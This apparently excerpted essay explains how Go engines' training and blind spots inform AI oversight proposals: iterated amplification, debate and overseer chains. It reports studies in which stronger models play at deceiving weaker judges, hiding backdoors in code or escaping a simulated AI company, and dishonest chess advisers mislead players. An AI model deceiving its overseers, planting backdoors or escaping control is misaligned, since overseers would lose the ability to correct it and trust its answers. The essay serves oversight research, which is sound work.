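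Engines can also have blind spots in positions that come up in ordinary games, though the reply assumes otherwise. One example is the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening that people actually play. Engines used to misplay it because it requires unusual moves that they seldom found in self-play, so Wu added many of its variations to KataGo's training by hand. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer without those variations, and Ryan Li, a professional, used the Flying Dagger to get an early lead against it and won. KataGo also has special code for ladders, a basic tactic in which one player chases a group across the board, because networks often misjudge them.

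A better network can still misjudge some moves. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network that should be much better than the main ones on a 9×9 board, but has different blind spots and will probably evaluate a small proportion of variations less accurately.

The argument that cyclic positions are rare is also weaker when someone has a reason to look for KataGo's errors. Pelrine could produce loops on purpose, and so can other players who learn the method. Rarity therefore doesn't protect a program that plays for a prize or settles a bet about a position one side has chosen.

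Someone reviewing a game can usually recognize the danger, which arises when a large group forms a loop and the opponent's stones surround it. It is then worth counting the liberties by hand and trying the capture on a board, because KataGo's 99% win estimate is weak evidence in such positions, even after millions of visits.

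## Iterated amplification: training on the verdicts of a longer search

Developers use longer searches to train engines as well as to check their quick judgements. They adjust a network until its initial evaluation of a position matches the search result. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way, and Leela and KataGo learned by similar methods. The day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on October 18, 2017, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared it to his own proposal for training AI systems on questions that people can't answer unaided.

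### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random settings and sees no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The network gives each legal move a prior and evaluates the position from −1 to +1.
2. MCTS runs 1,600 simulations from the position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability.
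3. The program plays a move based on these probabilities and searches again for the other side, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's priors towards the search's probabilities, and its evaluations towards the results of the games. The improved network then guides the next round of games.

In an invented example, the network gives move A a prior of 70% and move B 30%, and evaluates the position at +0.2. The search visits A 400 times and B 1,200 times, so its probabilities are 25% and 75%. The player to move later loses the game. Training adjusts the network to reduce

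(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the evaluation and z is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, p is the prior and π is the search's probability, and the sum covers all moves. The full formula also penalizes large network weights. In the example, the first part is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 and shrinks as the evaluation falls. The second part is 0.99 and would drop to 0.56 if the priors matched the search exactly.

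Training adjusts the network's priors to match the search and its evaluations to match the result of the game. The search relies on the same network, so if the search prefers a bad move, training makes the network prefer it too.

Even this result was sometimes an estimate, because the program saved time by resigning when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold. The researchers had it play a tenth of the games to the end regardless, and used these games to set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would give up a game it could have won. Each new version of the network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best earlier version to replace it.

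After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move with the highest prior probability, without any search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144 with search. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 when it used search too. The network alone was therefore almost as strong as the older program with search, but it could still learn much more from its own search.

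### A person in place of the search

Christiano's essay, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, presents this loop as a model for *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Many training methods need a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. AlphaGo Zero improves by repeatedly applying a step that makes a player better. If researchers could find a step that makes an AI system more capable without making it less aligned, repeating it might produce a system that is both powerful and aligned. Christiano didn't think a tree search for a simple goal in the real world would work, but he thought letting the system "think longer" might.

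Two details of the essay's account of AlphaGo Zero needed correcting, though neither mistake undermines the comparison. The essay includes a "rollout to see who wins" in the search, but Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program doesn't use rollouts, the fast random games that earlier programs used to estimate the winner. Completed games supply results for training, but outside the search. The essay also seems to suggest that the network is ready before the search begins, whereas the two work together from the first random game.

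*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*. In the amplification step, a person breaks a question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current AI system, and uses the answers to answer the original question. In the distillation step, the system learns to give the same final answer without the person or the subquestions. The person then works with copies of the improved system in the next round.

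In one of their examples, a person has to identify the largest risks in carrying out a hundred-page design document. The person might ask the system for the main risks in each chapter. In an earlier round, the system could have learned to answer questions about a chapter from a person who asked it about single pages, so nobody would need to read the whole document.

At first the system's answers are useless, and it can learn only from questions that the person answers alone. But its abilities could then grow quickly. Suppose the person always asks three subquestions and the system learns every answer perfectly. After the first round, the system does the work of one person. After the second, it does the work of four people, because it has learned from the person working with three copies of the first-round system. After ten rounds, it does the work of 29,524 people, each handling one small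 part of the question.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to another, and the system must find where a number ends up after up to 64 applications of the rule. To find where it ends up after 16, one can ask where it is after eight, then where that number is after eight more. A hand-written program split up the questions in place of a person, and a second network learned to imitate the program.

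The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. These results show that the loop can be stable without correct answers to train on. But the examples came from a program that always split the questions correctly, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it remains unknown whether people can split up real problems.

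### What takes the place of winning

In both AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification, the slower process provides the training targets for the faster one, and nobody supplies the right answer at each step. Christiano and colleagues say the main difference is that iterated amplification has no external objective. AlphaGo Zero's search looks for winning moves, and the rules of Go define winning. In amplification, only the way the person chooses and combines subquestions defines a good answer.

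Christiano reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong in 2019, and Charlie Steiner commented that search works as amplification because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the network's estimates tied to reality. Steiner later admitted he had misread part of the proposal, and found the comparison closer once he realized that splitting up questions corresponds to the search tree, but his point about winning still holds. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this had partly motivated the experiments.

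Another reader asked whether the questions a person answers without help might keep the system grounded in reality. Steiner agreed that they do when they supply training data, but pointed out that a game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random. There is no such result to show that an answer to a question about economic policy is bad.

Amplification builds up from a person's unaided answers to simple questions, much as a tablebase builds up from finished games to harder positions. The rules of the game determine a tablebase's simple cases and how to combine them, but amplification relies on a person's judgement for both. The person may answer a simple question wrongly, ask the wrong subquestions or give one answer too much weight.

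Some answers can be checked later, by running a program's tests or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people could judge economic policy by several years of growth, but this would be much too slow for training. Other questions depend partly on what people value, and for those, careful human judgement may be the best reference available.

A final score doesn't prevent every error. KataGo's training games all had winners, and it still misjudged loops of stones. But the score made the error undeniable once an opponent exploited it. Without a score, critics would have had to argue that KataGo was wrong, and many people would probably have believed the engine.

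### Playing well towards the wrong end

People usually judge a Go program only by how often it wins. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that this measure combines capability and alignment, and that a program can have one without the other. A weak program can still be aligned if its play is aimed at winning but fails. Someone could make a capable but misaligned program by attaching a strong search to a network that evaluates positions more or less arbitrarily. This program would be very good at reaching the positions it rated highly, whether or not they helped it win.

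This can happen on a small scale in AlphaGo Zero. If the network overrates a bad position, the search looks for ways to reach it. But the search also examines the positions that follow, and can lower the evaluation if they turn out to be bad. AlexMennen argues that the search therefore improves both capability and alignment, and that retraining then loses a little of each because the network only approximates the search. The loop works because these losses are smaller than the gains from search. On this view, Christiano's method can tolerate some loss during distillation, as long as the next round of amplification makes up for it.

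This condition is useful but can fail, as it did when KataGo searched longer and still misjudged loops. In amplification, the person would have to notice such an error, which would be difficult if every copy of the system made the same mistake and their answers supported one another.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that the method could work without a final score. His 2018 critique, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, includes Christiano's replies. In his view, AlphaGo keeps playing to win because of a "crisp formal loss function" at the end of the search. He contrasted it with an imaginary Go network that chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second network for longer, and repeats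 the process. If the original network would eventually stop improving, so will its successors, and no outside measure shows whether they are still getting better.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos might do well. But as he understood the proposal, each person would work for only a day, because collecting enough training examples would be impossible if each one took a month.

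Yudkowsky also argued that well-meaning people can carry out a plan that none of them understands. Suppose a huge team has to invent an advanced method for training neural networks, and each member can learn algebra in a day but doesn't know calculus. Yudkowsky suspected that if the team succeeded, its members would just be following the steps of a program they didn't understand. They couldn't tell whether it was doing good or harm, so their good intentions wouldn't affect the result.

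Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but he argued that a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimizes for the wrong thing. He thought developers could start with weak systems that don't do this, and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimization. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can break hard thinking into small pieces, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. The five artificial tasks don't settle it, since the researchers chose tasks they knew how to break up.

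A further objection is that distillation could introduce harmful features that people can't detect. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as secretly send phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, but Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation would require an extremely powerful AI, and that an inexact imitation could still have the problem.

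Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. He hoped that a smarter overseer, with some access to the system's internal workings, could spot the hidden features, and that other techniques could find situations where the system was likely to fail. The smarter overseer would come from amplification, so each round depends on the earlier rounds having gone well. Christiano said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either kind of check proved impossible.

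Language models have since become very good at imitating human writing, so that part of the proposal seems less far-fetched than it did in 2018. But Yudkowsky worried about convincing imitations, because they may differ from the original in ways that readers don't notice.

### How errors pass upwards

How much damage an early error does depends on whether later steps can correct it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a chain of d language models in which each works from the previous one's output. If each fails with probability V, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the result, then the chain fails with probability

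1 − (1 − V)^d

If each model in a chain of ten fails independently 5% of the time, and one failure is enough to make the chain fail, the chain fails about 40% of the time. In practice, a later model may correct an earlier one, which lowers the risk. Models of the same family also tend to share errors. If they always failed together, the chain would fail only 5% of the time, but in those cases no model could correct the others.

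In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method close to iterated amplification, but with no person involved. A model answers the parts of a problem, a fixed rule combines the answers, and the model trains on the result. In one task, a small network had to find routes through a grid of rooms. It started with single rooms. The researchers then repeatedly joined its own routes into longer ones through more rooms and trained it on those.

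A small difference in starting accuracy had a large effect. The table compares two starting networks after twelve rounds, by their average accuracy on grids of 2 to 13 rooms. The middle column is what a simple calculation gives if errors in different rooms are independent and one wrong room spoils the route:

| Starting accuracy on one room | Calculated average | Actual average after training |
|---|---|---|
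| 99.4% | 96% | 80.9% |
| 79.9% | 25% | 19.4% |

Both networks did worse than the calculation, perhaps because they also had to learn to produce a long route in one go and because each round trained them on mistakes from the round before.

Combining correct answers can also produce a wrong one. In another task, the network learned to add long numbers by adding shorter blocks of digits and writing the sums side by side. To add 1160 and 2245, it adds 11 and 22 to get 33, then 60 and 45 to get 105. Both sums are right, but the rule gives 33105 instead of 3405 because it doesn't carry digits between blocks. Training on such answers improved the network at first, then made it worse. When Shin and colleagues removed the problems that required a carry between blocks, the network kept improving and learned to solve that kind of problem too.

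The network did not recover in this way on a third task, which was to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string. The rule took the longest run in each half and returned the longer of the two, so it was always wrong when a longer run crossed the middle. Removing those cases made the training answers correct but left the network with no examples of them. When the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run in either half, accuracy was close to zero. Self-play may have left a similar gap in KataGo's training on loops.

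The method did help with more realistic problems. To find the year in which the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, for example, the model first answers that George III issued it, then that he died in 1820. Models trained on answers combined in this way improved, while models trained on their own direct answers made little progress. Yet in the first round, only 45% of the combined answers were correct for the smallest model and 65% for the largest.

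Shin and colleagues give a condition for when this training data is better than the model's direct answers. Let ε be the chance that at least one part is wrong, and ξ the chance that the combined answer would be wrong even if every part were right. The combined answer is then wrong at most ε + ξ of the time, so the data is better if that sum is below the model's error rate when it answers the full questions directly. If ε is 15% and ξ is 5%, the combined answer is wrong at most 20% of the time, an improvement for a model that gets 40% of the full questions wrong.

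This explains how a system can learn from imperfect versions of itself. But measuring ε and ξ requires correct answers, which the researchers had but which wouldn't be available for the questions iterated amplification is meant for.

### Chains of overseers

If a trusted system can safely oversee one that is slightly stronger, the stronger one might then oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treated each step as a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a stronger opponent, Houdini, which tries to deceive or escape it. As in chess, a difference in Elo ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning:

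1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G and H are the two sides' ratings at that game. Engels and colleagues had language models play each other in both roles, and measured how these ratings rose with the models' general ability, which they took from a public Elo ranking of chatbots.

Dividing the gap in general ability into more steps makes each one easier, but the overseer has to win every step. The best number of steps depends on whether the game favours the overseer. In the invented example below, the gap is 400 points, and both sides' ratings at the game rise one point for each point of general ability. The table compares a game in which the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent with one in which it has none:

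| Steps | With advantage: each step | With advantage: whole chain | No advantage: each step | No advantage: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 1.7% |

With the advantage, two steps are best. Without it, any extra step makes failure more likely.

Engels and colleagues made this calculation for four games, using the ratings they had measured and the best number of steps for each. These are the success rates for a 400-point gap in general ability:

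| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a weaker judge, with two models arguing opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide its role as the killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from an AI company in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while an overseer playing at random would almost never win the other games. The success rates fall further as the gap grows.

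The researchers tested only single steps and estimated the rates for whole chains by multiplying the chances together, which assumes that the steps are independent. If one overseer misses a flaw and its successor learns the same blind spot, as one engine can from another's training data, the later steps may be less reliable than estimated. The models were also only role-playing deception, as instructed. The low rates are a good reason not to assume that a chain will work, but they don't measure the risk for a particular AI system.

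AlphaGo Zero was a long chain too, with each network learning from searches by an earlier one. A weaker network could occasionally pass the 55% test by luck, but the results of later versions' games could still reveal the loss of strength. A chain of overseers may have no comparable test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that failures can persist from one model to its successors if attempts to correct them don't work. It recommends independent review and checks on whether oversight still works after the training method changes.

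Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help either. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge receives only what the previous one passes on, later judges can't have more detailed information than earlier ones, though they may reason better about the same information. If the first judge receives a fluent answer with no record of where it came from, the tenth can't recover that record. The proof no longer applies if the system also passes on outside evidence, such as the documents it retrieved, that a judge could check the answer against.

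## Debate: a strong opponent finds the mistake and a weaker judge checks it

An opponent that gains if the answer fails can also give a judge something to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a set limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Because one system wins only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

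In debate, the two debaters are about equally strong, and both are stronger than the judge. The opponent has to find a mistake that the judge can recognize but could not have found alone. When a stronger engine checks a weaker engine's move, by contrast, the stronger engine is the judge. That arrangement is closer to amplification, where the more capable process supplies the answers.

The debate proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

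### One game in place of the whole tree

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with Go. If AlphaZero recommends a move, only a person about as strong as AlphaZero can judge it directly. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, the first can reply, and so on until the game ends. Even a novice can then count the score. Whether the move was right depends on the whole tree of possible games, but one game between strong players is evidence about that tree.

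A debate in words works in a similar way. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of objections until a debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, so the judge never hears a full comparison of beaches and weather.

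A single line of play is only as reliable as the players who produce it. If two copies of KataGo debated by playing out Wang and colleagues' position with the separated black groups, a judge who counted the final score would wrongly decide for White 40% of the time.

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both debaters, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other can't refute. But identical copies share blind spots. Two copies of KataGo, for example, would both misjudge loops.

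### Settling a count by checking one number

Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how one branch can settle a claim about a huge collection. Here is a small version. There are six primes from 0 to 15, but Alice claims there are seven. Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each part, and the two counts must add up to seven. At least one of them is therefore wrong. Bob chooses a part to dispute, and Alice has to split that part too:

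| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime. Since 15 = 3 × 5, Alice loses. If Alice had given the true counts throughout, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute. For numbers up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 splits, and the judge would still have to check only one number.

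Without an opponent, the judge would have to guess where to look. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person working alone to check one AI's argument, for instance a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If one requirement in a hundred fails, ten random checks find it only about 10% of the time. An opponent who knows where the conflict is can point to it, so the judge needs only one check.

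Irving and colleagues state their general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in a reasonable time and makes no mistakes. Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can solve quickly. With one adviser, it can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check. With two debaters and enough turns, it can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. Perfect play in a game with a limited number of moves is one such problem.

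The result assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. At every step of the prime example, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong. If he disputes a half that Alice counted correctly, she can give true counts from then on and win with a false claim.

The 2018 paper also has an experiment in which the players came close to optimal play. A network acting as judge had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate version, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit announced in advance. Both used MCTS with 10,000 passes per move. The honest player could beat all nine possible lies in 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figure was 48.2% for random pixels and 85.2% for debate,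 but debate reached only 59.7% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. Unlike debaters who have to persuade a person in words, the players couldn't fake a pixel and could consult the judge network while they searched.

### A novice judges a sacrifice

Chess shows when a debate leaves the judge with something to check. In this invented example, it is White's turn:

- **White:** king on g1, queen on c4, knight on h6, pawns on f2, g2 and h2
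- **Black:** king on h8, queen on b2, rook on f8, pawns on g7 and h7

One engine recommends moving the queen to g8, next to Black's king. The other engine objects that this loses the queen. A novice can't tell which is right, so the engines play it out. The knight protects the queen, so the king can't capture it, and Black's only legal move is to take it with the rook. The knight then gives check from f7. The novice can see that Black's own rook and pawns fill every square the king could move to, and that nothing can capture the knight, so it is checkmate. Because Black had no other legal move, this one line proves that the sacrifice wins.

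In Plaskett's puzzle, Black often does have a choice. A debate would show the novice only one of the many lines in a complete certificate. The novice can recognize the checkmate at the end but can't tell whether Black defended well. The novice trusts the line because Black's engine would have won the debate by finding a better defence. If that engine overlooks the best defence, as the puzzle's composer did, the novice will accept a flawed argument.

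Now suppose White gives up a rook for a bishop, hoping for a long attack. After 20 moves, White is still two points behind in material. White's engine scores the position at +1.2, and Black's engine scores it at 0.0. The novice can see the missing material but not whether the attack makes up for it. If the debate stops here, the novice has to choose between two evaluations, just as at the start.

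The engines could play on until someone wins, but the loser may have made the decisive mistake long after the sacrifice. Irving and colleagues note this problem in Go, where an amateur can easily see who won but not which moves were mistakes.

They suggest that the judge should also reward a debater who shows that a question can't be settled within the limit. If Alice says a game will take more than 100 moves, Bob can try to win sooner, and if he fails, the judge should treat the question as open. This would be better for the novice than a confident wrong answer. However, debate would be useless if a debater could always win by claiming ignorance.

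A verbal argument can sometimes settle a position that a line of moves can't. In the fortress with White's bishop and pawn on h5, the defending engine could give the short argument about the corner square, and the opposing engine could look for a flaw in it. A novice can follow that argument without trusting either engine's score.

### Honest and dishonest chess advisers

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed using chess to study advice from AI systems that people can't trust. A player would receive advice from a much stronger program without knowing whether its goal was to help the player win or lose. Researchers could then measure how likely the adviser has to be honest before the player benefits from listening. A dishonest adviser would need moves that look good but fail later. Even an honest adviser would have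 to recommend moves that look good to the player, which may rule out the strongest ones. Miller and colleagues suggested letting both kinds of adviser debate in front of the player, but they didn't run the experiment.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a small trial, one game in which Alex, a player rated very roughly 800 to 900, received advice from three people rated about 1500 to 1600. Zane advised honestly, while the other two tried to make Alex lose. Alex beat the computer opponent but gave a 70% probability that aphyer, one of the dishonest advisers, was the honest one.

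Some advice had the opposite effect from what the adviser intended. Zane honestly recommended a queen move that might have lost the game. To gain Alex's trust, aphyer made up a warning that the queen would be trapped, and an engine later showed that the danger was real. Near the end, Zane recommended a sacrifice to reach a simpler winning position, but Alex and the others found it suspicious and Alex played something else. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should avoid suggesting moves that look suspicious, even if they are right.

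Alex's win is weak evidence that people can handle dishonest advice. The dishonest advisers spent the first half of the game suggesting mostly good moves, and the computer played so badly that the advisers ran out of time to do damage. Zane organized only one more game, in which a beginner lost after capturing a rook on a dishonest adviser's suggestion, although the honest adviser called the capture a horrible blunder. The beginner was also short of time and unsure of chess notation.

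Longer arguments didn't necessarily help the judge. Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, wrote both sides of a debate about a chess position and asked readers to choose a move. All three readers who gave an answer, one of them rated 2100, chose the dishonest side's move. But Willis said the two moves were close in strength, so this was a hard test.

In a second position, readers could question the advisers. One reader, who estimated their rating at about 1450, was 75% confident in the dishonest adviser and chose its move. According to Stockfish, the move turned an advantage of about two pawns into a disadvantage of two. Six moves into the engine's line, the reader still couldn't tell why Black was winning.

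The advisers in this second test answered only the reader's questions and didn't respond to each other. The reader never asked the honest adviser about the flaw in the losing move, so the adviser had no chance to expose it. In a real debate, the honest adviser could have attacked the move directly, but the refutation would still have ended in a position the reader couldn't judge.

### A flaw that neither side can find

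In Willis's example, the honest side could at least have known where the flaw was. But sometimes an honest debater knows that an argument is wrong and can't find the mistake, which researchers call the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example about prime numbers.

Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. Alice divides the numbers below it into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows one of Alice's claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, so Bob can't tell which range to dispute. Alice may not know either.

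In this case Bob could try to show the judge the quick test instead. The problem is more serious without such a shortcut, because the judge has to decide what Bob's failure means. If Alice wins whenever Bob can't find the flaw, false arguments can win by being complicated, but if Bob wins by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, true but complicated arguments will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments had already appeared in experiments without anyone designing them.

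### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring more of Alice. In one version, Alice writes out every step of the argument, Bob points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can always win with roughly the effort needed to solve the task, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

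This is like writing out a complete certificate for a checkmate and letting the opponent choose which line to check. The novice has little to check, but someone has to produce the whole certificate. The method therefore works only for arguments that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time. It would not help with a correct chess evaluation that an engine can't turn into such an argument.

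Human judgements also vary, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She estimates that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

The number of people needed is fixed but large. The published formula requires about 20 million samples of the disputed step, even when the final conclusion is no more sensitive to errors than a single judgement. The researchers presumably chose the constants to make the proof simple, and a practical version might need far fewer samples. The number grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity, so an argument in which small errors add up would need many more.

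### Estimating where the flaw might be

The protocol in the 2025 paper is meant to keep the short debates of the original proposal. Alice still breaks a claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

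Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to at most one point. Alice's reward is proportional to this error, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw. Bob can win without finding the flaw, and the computation he needs is bounded relative to Alice's. But this bound grows about eightfold with every extra claim, so the method requires Alice to split an argument into only a few parts at a time.

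An honest Alice faces a new difficulty because Bob can also express doubt about true claims. The proof therefore requires a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in any of its parts. If each part has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ε is 1/4. The conclusion then always changes, so ρ is 4. Now suppose an argument has ten steps that all have to be right. If each is wrong 10% of the time, and never two at once, the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10. A chess sacrifice that works only if White finds ten exact moves in a row is unstable in the same way.

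The method will reject a true argument that has no stable version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because the method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Even a stable argument may bring only a small reward. The honest side's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/4,096, on a scale where the final round's payoff can be as high as 1. A difference that small could be hard to detect in training.

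The main theorem of an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

Both of these methods treat human judgement as the standard of correctness, so neither offers a way to handle mistakes that people share. Zhang and colleagues instead allow for human error, and show that adding checks weakens the guarantee that a true claim will pass. If someone carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 60% chance of passing ten checks. They also describe earlier experiments in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments but disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

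### Trials with language models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model recognize a stronger model's correct answers. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree and made its own arguments. The comparison, called *consultancy*, had no critic. In both cases, the judge could see the problem and the proposed solution.

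The main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The researchers also reviewed a selection of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the answer itself:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change with debate, in points | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
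|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs and made no detectable difference to the other two. The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In all three pairs that debate helped, the judge approved fewer wrong answers, which is especially useful in training because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat it.

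Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two critic-judge pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic. A novice who compares two engines' scores without playing out the disputed line makes a similar mistake. With only five pairs, the researchers can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability.

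The successful judges did equally well when they saw only the opening statements, without the rebuttals, and they gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. So the benefit came from one independent critique. In theory, debate gets its power from following a dispute through many rounds, but this experiment gives no evidence that the models made use of that.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also found that extra turns made no significant difference. They used 100 school mathematics questions and one weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and some of the stronger models had a calculator. They compared how strongly the judge believed a model arguing for the true answer with how strongly it believed one arguing for a false answer. The judge's accuracy alone could be misleading, because today's models usually choose the correct answer.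 A judge that believed everything would therefore often be right, but it would give the models no reason to be honest.

By this measure, debate gave honesty the largest advantage of the methods they tested. Consultancy, in which the judge could question a single adviser, did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The researchers think the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. Something similar may have happened to the reader of Willis's debate, who became 75% confident in the wrong adviser after asking several questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest their questions may have been too simple for longer debates to help.

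Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts but didn't train a model on them. A model rewarded for winning debates might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, just as KataGo's attacker learned to exploit KataGo's. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge on the kind of question developers want to debate. Developers can only check this on questions with known answers, and nobody has the answers to the questions that most need a debate.
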